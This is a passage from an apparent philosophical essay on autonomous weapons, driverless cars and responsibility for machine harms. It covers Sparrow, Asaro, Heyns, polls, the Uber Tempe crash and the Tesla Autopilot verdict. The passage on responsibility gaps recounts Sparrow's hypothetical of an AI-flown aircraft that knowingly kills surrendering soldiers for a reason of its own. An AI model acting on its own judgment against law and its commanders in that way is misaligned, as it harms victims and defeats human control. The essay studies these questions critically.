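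Requiring a person for each attack would limit how much killing a small group can do, even if that person judged targets no better than the machine. If one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people to operate, a thousand simultaneous attacks would take 3,000 to 6,000 people, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. A thousand autonomous drones might need only a few people.

A rule requiring human approval would be easy to evade if one operator could approve a thousand targets with a single click, so it would also have to restrict how many attacks one person may approve. Terrorists would ignore the rule, and controls on making and selling the weapons would probably do more against them.

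Dombrovszki considers a related worry, that armies with autonomous weapons will go to war more readily because they have such an advantage. He replies that gunpowder, steel ships and nuclear weapons also gave one side an advantage, so the objection would condemn nearly every new military technology. This is a fair answer about going to war, but it works less well against the worry that a few people could kill on a large scale. Armies with gunpowder still needed thousands of men willing to fire, whereas nuclear weapons don't. Governments have promised to keep human control over nuclear weapons more clearly than over any other weapon.

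Someone could hijack a fleet of driverless cars and kill many people, but the manufacturer is trying to prevent that, and better security would reduce the danger. An attack drone is made to kill the people its owner chooses, so security against hijackers doesn't protect people from the owner. The Phalanx poses little danger of this kind, since it can hit only what comes near the ship. Police robots pose a great deal of it, because a government with ten thousand of them could put down a protest without finding any officers willing to shoot.

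### Banning the weapon and the driver

Sparrow would prohibit autonomous weapons and, one day, human drivers. The argument against drivers, which he makes with Howard, has four steps:

1. When a safer driverless car is available, a person who takes the wheel adds to the danger for everyone nearby.
2. Those people haven't agreed to the extra danger, and nobody has to impose it in order to travel.
3. Imposing such a danger is wrong, as it is when someone drives drunk.
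4. So once driverless cars are safer for third parties, driving should be illegal.

Sparrow and Howard support the third step by pointing to public approval of laws against drunk driving and growing approval of laws on passive smoking. They also hold that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars are safer than human drivers. Their argument concerns a car that can handle cities and sealed country roads, but Waymo's record covers only parts of a few American cities, so the argument doesn't yet apply to most journeys. Even when it does, Sparrow and Howard expect the law to change slowly, because people keep their cars for about ten years and some love driving. They think a likely first change is a law requiring new cars to drive themselves and to have no manual option.

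Sparrow treats a lower death toll as close to decisive for cars, but not in war. Arkin had argued that autonomous weapons need only behave better than human soldiers, who often behave badly. Sparrow replied that this is arguably the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow suggests that when innocent lives are at stake, the standard might have to be perfection.

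That is convincing about deliberate killing but less so about honest mistakes. A drone that mistakes an umbrella for a rifle makes the same kind of error as a car that mistakes a child for a shadow. If making fewer errors counts heavily in favour of the car, it should count at least somewhat in favour of the drone. Sparrow says it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance from soldiers even though they seldom achieve it, but here "expect" means "demand". A commander also has to predict what will happen. If she predicts that her soldiers will mistakenly kill more civilians than a drone would, she has at least some reason to send the drone.

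Self-driving cars raise a similar doubt. Because a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, careful people who switched to a car that was only safer than the average driver could be taking on extra risk to benefit others. Sparrow and Howard accept that a Kantian, who considers what we owe each individual, might want to wait until the car is better than the best human driver. They answer that governments should generally add up the harm in public policy, particularly on health, and that cars will quickly close the gap between the average and the best driver anyway. So Sparrow treats total harm as decisive on the roads but not in war, which is consistent only if something about war changes how deaths should count.

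A better reason is his own view that sending a robot to kill people profoundly disrespects their humanity. A driverless car doesn't target anyone, so this objection doesn't apply to it, however many errors it makes. He concedes that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and that this makes the case against the weapons weaker than many critics would like.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), a published reply to Sparrow with nearly the same title as his own paper, calls his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". The challenge is serious because, as Sparrow himself says, an officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom it will kill. But if the reply is right, it shows that an attack drone is like a cruise missile, not that it is like a driverless taxi. Sparrow's two bans are compatible, though the talk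 of perfection does little to show it. His older paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), argues that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. That argument is harder to reconcile with his later view that a driverless car's engineers are responsible for its crashes.

Sparrow's reason for setting aside the Phalanx, a ship's gun, is also awkward. He calls a weapon autonomous only if there is some uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it is working perfectly. The Phalanx is too predictable to qualify, so he calls it automatic. But it would be just as predictable when it fired at a crewed aircraft, and his objection about respect would seem to apply there. If the problem is using a machine to kill people, the machine's predictability shouldn't matter so much.

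### The campaign's civilian exemption

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began calling for a ban in 2013. Goose, whose organisation coordinated the campaign, wrote in Ethik und Militär that the ban was not meant to impede "full autonomy in the civilian sphere". The campaign also did not target existing defensive systems such as Germany's Mantis, which shoots down incoming rockets.

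Whether the exemption is consistent depends on the reason for the ban. Goose's article mentions coding errors, cyber attacks and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. All of these apply to driverless cars, so by themselves they can't justify banning the weapons and exempting the cars. The article also quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, who said that humans should make decisions that take life or have "other grave consequences" for people. Being refused a ventilator is a grave consequence, so the campaign can't adopt Heyns's whole principle and also leave hospitals free to automate decisions about who gets one.

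It can keep the exemption if it relies on what is distinctive about the weapons. They use force on people, they often need judgments that nobody can make in advance, and they could let a tyrant do without willing soldiers. But these reasons don't fit a boundary between military and civilian life, because all three are also reasons to oppose an armed police robot, which is civilian. The campaign may have moved in this direction. The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* (2026) now lists "digital dehumanisation" among the campaign's issues, alongside military uses.

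The treaty talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention on weapons used in armed conflict, so a government that complied with any resulting agreement could probably still give its police a robot that decides for itself when to shoot. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that even on weapons of war, governments agreed in November only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

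## The objection to being killed without human judgment

An attack drone may one day choose its targets more reliably than any soldier. Objections to its error rate would then no longer apply, but some philosophers and lawyers would still forbid it to choose whom to kill. Their view is easiest to examine in a case where a drone correctly identifies an enemy soldier who is a lawful target under the laws of war, kills him and harms nobody else. If that wrongs him, the wrong must lie in how the decision to kill him was made.

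### Can anyone hand over the authority to kill?

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that the authority to use lethal force can't pass to a machine. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Killing in war is legitimate only if someone with the authority to kill has made an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake.
2. A commander can pass that authority only to another responsible human being, and must then oversee how that person uses it.
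3. An automated process is not a responsible human being.
4. So nobody can pass the authority to an automated process, however few mistakes it makes.

Asaro finds the first premise implicit in the laws of war. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Red Cross guidelines on what counts require, among other things, that the act be designed to help one side and hurt the other. A shopkeeper who shoots a looting soldier in self-defence doesn't meet that condition, so an attacker needs some idea of why the shopkeeper fired. Asaro concludes that the law gives combatants a duty to deliberate as well as to get the answer right. He compares this with a trial, where the defendant has a right to argue that a rule doesn't fit the case. A program that always predicted the correct verdict would not give the defendant a chance to make that argument.

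A soldier in a trench gets no hearing from a human enemy either. The drafters of the laws of war assumed human judgment because only humans could fight. That doesn't show they chose to require it, but it's a fair reason not to drop human judgment by accident.

If a machine made fewer mistakes, Asaro would use it as an adviser and leave the decision to a person. Ramos makes the same recommendation in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), drawing on a battle in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. His Ranger platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

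Ramos thinks AI might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he would not have let it decide. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and in his view AI can compute probabilities about the child but can't judge. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. So his objection is largely about what machines can do in close combat, though he thinks the limit is structural and more data won't fix it. His story can't establish that limit, because in it human judgment failed despite good communications and elite troops, but it does make a good case for using AI as an adviser.

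However, if the machine only advises, people may reject its good advice. Doctors in the kidney trial rejected about half of GPT-5's helpful corrections, and if officers did the same, some civilians would die because a person made the final decision. Asaro seems prepared to accept this, since he would require human review even of a process that was measurably better than people.

The best objection to his argument is that artillery already kills many people whom nobody has considered individually. If the first premise requires a decision about each person, it forbids most artillery. If it requires only a decision about each use of force, an officer satisfies it by judging that a trench is a military target and that shelling it is worth the expected harm. But an officer who sends a drone to attack whoever is in that trench during the next five minutes makes the same judgments, and so satisfies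 it too.

Asaro could reply that a drone searching a whole district makes a choice that, with artillery, the officer makes himself. His argument is therefore strong against a weapon that searches for targets all day, but much weaker against one that carries out an attack a person has just considered.

His principle doesn't apply to defibrillators or driverless cars because they don't use lethal force against anyone. But he adds that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about other rights, such as decisions to evict people or deny them healthcare. The objection could therefore extend to software that allocates ventilators without human review. If there were time, an appeal to a doctor might be enough to protect the patient's right to question the decision.

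### Dignity and the hope of mercy

Christof Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks first whether machines can choose targets properly, and then whether they should do so even if they can. He doesn't idealise soldiers, whose compliance with the laws of war he calls "appallingly low". He still thinks the answer to the second question is no:

1. The right to life protects a dignified life and not just biological survival, and a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill still has a right to dignity.
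2. Killing people respects their dignity only if a human being has considered whether it is really necessary in the particular case.
3. When a fully autonomous weapon kills, no human being has considered this.
4. So the weapon violates its target's dignity, even if the target is legitimate.

Heyns supports the second premise with examples from peacetime law. Many lawyers think mandatory death sentences violate the right to life, because a legislature decides in advance that everyone in some category must die. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because of the dignity of the people on board. Heyns thinks that someone who programs a weapon also decides to kill without facing the actual case.

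These examples don't transfer easily to war. The airliner's passengers were innocent, and the laws of war, as Heyns acknowledges, allow a commander to attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, without showing that any of them poses an immediate threat. If killing people by category violates their dignity, then human armies constantly violate it too.

His argument about mercy seems better to me as a description of what would be lost, though "better" here needs some care.

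 A practice can be worth regretting without being one that anybody has a right to.

In December 1943, the German pilot Franz Stigler found a badly damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. A machine that fired whenever the law allowed would have destroyed it. Heyns admits that people under attack rarely have a real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but he thinks the hope of doing so matters and that the world would be bleaker without that hope.

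Engineers could program a weapon to spare any aircraft too damaged to fight. Such a rule would not be mercy, but it would have saved the bomber crew that the German pilot Franz Stigler spared in 1943. The discretion that let Stigler spare them also lets other soldiers murder prisoners, and nobody knows how the number of people spared compares with the number murdered.

Defenders of autonomous weapons also argue that a target is no worse off being killed by a machine than by a soldier. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* discusses a version of this objection from the military analyst Paul Scharre, and accepts that machines would not kill in a fundamentally different way from human soldiers. The article answers that the wrong is a failure of the respect that moral agents owe each other. Sparrow takes a similar view in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016).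 He doubts that a weapon is evil in itself just because it can't tell soldiers from civilians, since an army can put even anti-personnel mines behind a fence with warning signs. He thinks the attitude a weapon expresses towards its victims matters too.

Artillery is a problem for this answer. A gunner knows in a general way that he is shelling human beings, and a commander who launches a drone can know the same. If that awareness makes the gunner's attack respectful enough, it's hard to see why it wouldn't do the same for the commander's. If artillery is disrespectful too, the objection is to much of modern war rather than to machines.

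Heyns avoids some of this because he doesn't require a person to approve every shot. He imagines a weapon that enters a building full of civilians and kills only the enemy commander inside. He thinks it could be under meaningful human control, since a person chose the target and the weapon works in a confined space soon after its release. Before allowing such a weapon, he would still want to know how easily armies could abuse it.

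The hardest case for his view is one in which fully autonomous weapons would save many lives. He would still prohibit them, and he compares this with refusing to torture a prisoner even when torture might save people. But refusing to torture spares the prisoner, while prohibiting autonomous weapons spares the enemy soldier only a particular kind of death, since a human may lawfully kill him instead. Civilians, who have dignity too, would die because of the extra mistakes humans make.

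Heyns also replies that people who leave the killing to machines will have less incentive to prevent wars. He may be right, but this is a prediction about consequences, so it can't support a prohibition meant to hold regardless of them.

Heyns exempts driverless cars because their designers are trying to avoid the harm. That reason answers his objection to targeting people, but it works less well for his claim that a weapon's accidental victims also suffer an indignity, because a pedestrian hit by a swerving car has had no more individual consideration than they have. The argument doesn't apply to a defibrillator, which treats its patient. It may apply to ventilator software, because he wants meaningful human control to guide the use of AI in general.

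### Killing for no reason at all

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections that better technology could not remove. One concerns rules:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can reduce moral judgment to rules.
2. People can't do that.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgment.

The second premise draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. That is plausible, but the first premise has aged badly. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) objected at the time that a machine might learn from sample cases without anyone writing the rules. Learned models now work this way, and some of them can discuss a moral dilemma in detail. A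 critic can still say that producing a good judge's answers isn't the same as judging. But then the objection no longer depends on rules, and it needs the second argument, which is about reasons:

1. Whoever makes a decision to kill ought to make it for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for reasons, because it has nothing like the attitudes of a person who takes something as a reason.
3. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill, even when it chooses the right target.

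Purves and colleagues illustrate this with a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He follows orders and obeys the laws of war, but he never sees the suffering he causes as a reason to hold back. They expect readers to be uneasy about sending him to fight, and argue that we should feel the same unease about autonomous weapons.

The example is less clear than it looks, because part of the unease may come from a suspicion that the man in it will do something terrible once nobody is watching. The story rules this out, but the suspicion is hard to ignore. Dombrovszki raises a different objection, that soldiers act under orders, so it may be enough for their commanders to have the right intention. On that view, the machine only carries out the commander's intention, as an artillery shell does.

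Real soldiers don't always kill for good reasons either. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted to or had witnessed "staggering". *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to send a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This seems right for a soldier who kills out of hatred, but less obviously so for an army in which most soldiers take killing seriously, unless the weapon also saves lives.

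Purves and colleagues reply that an army that can't screen out every sociopath is different from one that deploys them in large numbers as a matter of policy. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the policy would be wrong if it killed far fewer innocent people. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier with sound moral judgment who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would hit 15 more wrong targets than the machine.

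Purves and colleagues hold that their objection always counts against an autonomous weapon, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the weapon made significantly fewer mistakes than a soldier. They apply this to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Such a mine would be open to the objection because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, whereas an ordinary mine doesn't choose at all. But it would also spare civilians, and that has to be weighed against the objection.

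The welfare of an army's own soldiers also matters. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) opposes a ban for now, partly because these weapons could spare soldiers death, psychological injury and the risk of doing wrong. Once such effects count, the objection from reasons can't settle by itself whether a person must choose each target. Someone also has to estimate the error rates and decide how many lives it is worth losing to have targets chosen for the right reasons.

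### Does the argument also condemn driverless cars?

Purves and colleagues noticed that most people who dislike autonomous weapons are happy with driverless cars, and they hoped to find an objection that applies to the weapons but not the cars. They admit that a sound objection might apply to both. A driverless car can't act for reasons any more than an autonomous weapon can, and it may have to choose whom to hit.

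They hope to exempt the car because its makers have a peaceful purpose and because it will seldom make a lethal choice. Rarity can't be a complete answer, because if every life-or-death decision requires the right reasons, a car that makes one in ten years still makes it without them. But rarity does help if the objection can be weighed against the lives a car saves. The car's safety comes mostly from seeing more and reacting faster, and it almost never has to settle a moral dilemma, so the objection is small and the lives saved are many. The same weighing could also support using a sufficiently accurate weapon.

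The appeal to purpose is more promising. Many people would be content with a sociopathic ambulance driver who never crashes and always arrives on time, even though he doesn't care about the lives that depend on him. If so, the sociopathic soldier troubles them because he kills people deliberately and sees nothing bad in it. The first premise should then require the right reasons only from someone who sets out to use lethal force on people. This would exempt the taxi, the defibrillator and a ship's gun firing at missiles, but not the same gun firing at a crewed aircraft.

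Purves and colleagues don't seem to need the exemption. They write that any AI making morally serious decisions should have to meet a high bar, and that perhaps "no autonomous system could meet this bar". Applied to cars, that would lead to a great deal of avoidable harm if the safety record of driverless taxis holds up elsewhere. The narrower premise keeps what is convincing in the soldier example and avoids that harm.

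### What public aversion can justify

Many people share the intuition behind these arguments. In an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020, 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons. Two-thirds of those opposed said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

It is harder to find out whether people would accept worse outcomes to keep a human in charge. The Quinnipiac poll on medical scans doesn't show whether they would, because most respondents wanted the human and the AI together, and many of them probably expected the pair to be more accurate than the AI alone.

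In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested attitudes to machines making moral decisions. Participants disliked the idea in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. In two of the studies, the aversion persisted even when the decision turned out well. This is some evidence that the objection doesn't depend on results, though a good result in one case differs from a lower error rate.

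Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka addressed the question more directly in a survey experiment with Americans, published in 2024. Support for autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people thought they were compared with weapons under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that people opposed the weapons out of concern for dignity. Horowitz had earlier found that Americans became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. So at least some people who report a moral objection to pollsters seem to relax it when lives are at stake.

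The largest collection of data on machine ethics doesn't help much with this objection. *Moral Machine* (Awad, 2017) describes a website that had gathered 30 million decisions from more than 3 million visitors about what a driverless car should do in a dilemma. The visitors chose between outcomes, so their answers don't show whether they wanted a car to make the decision.

A democracy can legitimately refuse to buy a weapon because the public is averse to it, just as voters may refuse other things without proving that they are immoral. Public aversion may also have some moral significance of its own. If disrespect depends partly on convention, as Sparrow concedes, then a widespread belief that death by machine is degrading helps to make it degrading. This reason would weaken if people got used to the weapons.

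Aversion to a machine's decision doesn't show that the decision is wrong in itself, and it is a poor reason to let more civilians die. Most of these surveys were also of people who are unlikely ever to be near an autonomous weapon. Civilians in a war zone have more at stake, and they may or may not prefer whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes. Surveying them would be more useful than polling more Americans.

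## Who is responsible when no person decided

A pilot who bombs surrendering enemy soldiers commits a war crime, and a court can try him for it. In 2007, Sparrow imagined an aircraft flown by an advanced AI doing the same thing without any malfunction. The AI knows that the soldiers have laid down their weapons, and it kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow could find nobody suitable to put on trial.

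Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that no person can fairly be blamed for because a machine chose the act. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which is about learning machines in general. Makers and operators are traditionally held responsible for what their machines do. Matthias argued that they can't in principle predict how a learning machine will behave, so it is wrong to hold them responsible for its behaviour. He thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

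Most learned models in life-critical use stop learning before release and change only when the maker updates them. This weakens Matthias's argument because the maker can test what it sells, though the maker still can't foresee every individual act.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow's argument is about war, and he draws a stronger conclusion:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
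2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, nobody fits that description.
3. So armies may not use such weapons.

He defends the opening premise as the least that soldiers owe their enemies. Killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. The relatives of those killed are also entitled to know who was responsible and why their family members died. He adds a practical reason, which is that war crimes trials need a defendant.

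Sparrow agrees that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither encouraged nor could have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

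Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. He thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence but do not determine what the weapon does.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering that people could feel sorry for, so switching off a drone doesn't count. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk.

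Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders don't fully control them, but who are too young to bear full responsibility. An army could still declare the commander responsible for everything a weapon did, but Sparrow objects that this might punish the commander for something he couldn't control. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the commander.

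Sparrow's argument depends on a machine being independent enough to relieve its commander of blame but not enough to deserve any itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument as resting on an incoherent assumption. Child soldiers suggest that such a middle ground exists, but a child has wishes and fears that may lead him to disobey. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier has made an error that is nothing like a child's choice, so Sparrow's reason for excusing the commander doesn't apply.

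### Sending the weapon is also a choice

A commander who can't predict a weapon's individual acts may still know how often it goes wrong. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks surrendering soldiers in one of every 200 encounters with them. Over 200 encounters, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the commander sends the drone anyway, he has knowingly accepted that risk, and others can judge whether he had a good enough reason. If nobody has tested the drone, sending it is reckless.

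This reply seems right, but it changes what the commander is to blame for. He is responsible for taking an unjustified risk with people's lives, which is a lesser wrong than murdering the particular soldiers who died. Sparrow might say that the soldiers' relatives are owed more, but the relatives of people killed by a drunk driver are in much the same position. The driver didn't choose his victims either, and few people think nobody is to blame for their deaths.

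In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Responsibility for a bad attack could be divided among the officer who approved the weapon after poor tests, the one who sent it into a crowded district, and anyone who ignored earlier reports of mistakes. Sparrow considers each candidate separately and finds none suitable, which makes it easy to overlook that several people may share the blame.

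Another suggestion is that an officer could accept responsibility in advance by signing for the weapon and agreeing to answer for whatever it did. Sparrow's worry that this would be unfair is convincing if the officer could go to prison, since a signature doesn't make a careful officer guilty of murder. It is much less convincing if the officer would lose a command or have to explain the attack in public. People often accept jobs on those terms, and a minister may resign over a failure she knew nothing about.

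Some deaths are also nobody's fault even when people make every decision. A careful driver can kill a child who runs out from behind a van. Sparrow allows for accidents in war, but says that a weapon is unacceptable if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. But most of the people killed by a reliable weapon would be those its commander meant it to attack, and he could be held responsible for those deaths as he is for deaths in an artillery strike. The only deaths for which nobody was responsible would be those caused by errors that remained after everyone had taken proper care.

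### Blame, guilt, payment and explanation

"Who is responsible?" can be a request for several different things, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

| Kind of responsibility | What it usually requires | Who bears it after a machine kills by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Someone acted wrongly and could have known better | Anyone who was careless, or nobody |
| Criminal guilt | A crime, usually with intent, recklessness or serious negligence | Often nobody |
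| Liability to pay | A law that makes someone pay, sometimes without fault | The maker, the owner or an insurer |
| Duty to explain and correct | Knowledge of the machine and the power to change it | The maker and the operator, even if they did nothing wrong |

Criminal guilt is the hardest kind of responsibility to assign. Under the laws of war, a commander can be guilty because he failed to stop his subordinates' crimes when he knew or should have known about them. A drone can't commit a crime, so this rule doesn't straightforwardly apply. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses work by the legal scholar Neha Jain on other doctrines that might apply to individuals. But even a large gap in criminal law wouldn't prevent a government from compensating the victims or withdrawing the weapon.

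Sparrow's premise is about just war, so it doesn't directly rule out driverless cars or medical devices, but some of his reasons seem to apply to them. The family of a pedestrian killed by a driverless taxi also wants to know who was responsible, and Matthias's argument covers any machine that learns.

If having no person to blame were enough to rule out a machine, it would rule out driverless taxis that have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. More people would be hurt so that victims could have someone to blame. Hardly any victim would choose that beforehand, especially if the taxi company had to pay compensation and fix the fault either way. The case against a conventional defibrillator is weaker still, because the device follows written rules and investigators can usually find out why it failed to give a shock.

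The same reasoning would favour a weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. But a civilian in a war zone usually has no insurer to claim from and no regulator to complain to. If such a weapon kills her husband and nobody can be blamed, she may get nothing. The gap in responsibility is therefore a more serious objection to weapons than to taxis, because courts and regulators protect people on the road much better than people in war.

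### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that a person gets blamed for something the machine did. A car's crumple zone is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators cut back the reactor's emergency water. Within two weeks, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and plant managers had put up with clogging filters for weeks instead of shutting the reactor down.

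Elish finds a similar mismatch in aviation. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. The handover went wrong on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people.

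Operators don't always get the blame. Newspapers blamed the Therac-25's overdoses on the computer, although an operator had entered the commands. Elish points out that the operators couldn't have known the machine was malfunctioning, and that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She also mentions a different risk in that case. So many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to hold any of them responsible, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands.

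Her evidence is mostly press coverage of a few famous accidents, so it can't show how common moral crumple zones are. But it exposes a weakness in relying on a human operator to close the responsibility gap. A soldier who has two seconds to approve a strike gives the army someone to blame. If he had no real chance of spotting the mistake, blaming him is as unfair as blaming Sparrow's commander.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

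On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, sets out the last few seconds:

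| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg while the car is doing about 45 mph |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her, but it didn't correctly predict her path or slow down. By the time it detected the danger, it could no longer avoid hitting her within the braking limits Uber had set. Braking hard would still have reduced the force of the impact, but Uber had designed the system not to do that and relied instead on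 Vasquez, who wasn't looking.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Managers could review video of their drivers but rarely did. Uber later told investigators that its updated software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

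The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of its drivers, and its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and Arizona had done too little to oversee the tests. The agency doesn't assign blame, and lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in a claim for damages.

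In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody else was prosecuted. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

Uber paid and changed its cars and procedures, and investigators explained what had happened, but only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, got a criminal record. Elish, writing before the charges, had noticed how quickly attention moved to Vasquez. Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

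Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had the power to stop the car, her job was to watch the road, and she chose to stream a show. It seems fair to blame her for that. But Uber gave one person a job that people are known to do badly, removed the second person, disabled the Volvo's backup braking, and seldom checked whether she was watching the road. What happened to her is less unfair than the fact that nobody faced criminal consequences for those decisions.

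### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide responsibility more finely. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance software on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

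McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the jury valued the harm at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

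The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and that everyone knew drivers using such systems had to stay alert. The brief warns that punishing a company for leaving out further safety technology will discourage it from offering any.

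The point about the accelerator is a good reason to put most of the blame on McGee, as the jury did, but it doesn't show that Tesla deserved none. A company that sells a system that tempts drivers to pay less attention can foresee that some will stop paying attention, and people outside the car never agreed to that risk. Whether the company also deserves a $200 million punishment is a separate question. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the award because the jury found the driver primarily responsible, but two parties can both deserve punishment for the same death, even if one deserves more.

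The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

### A car with nobody driving

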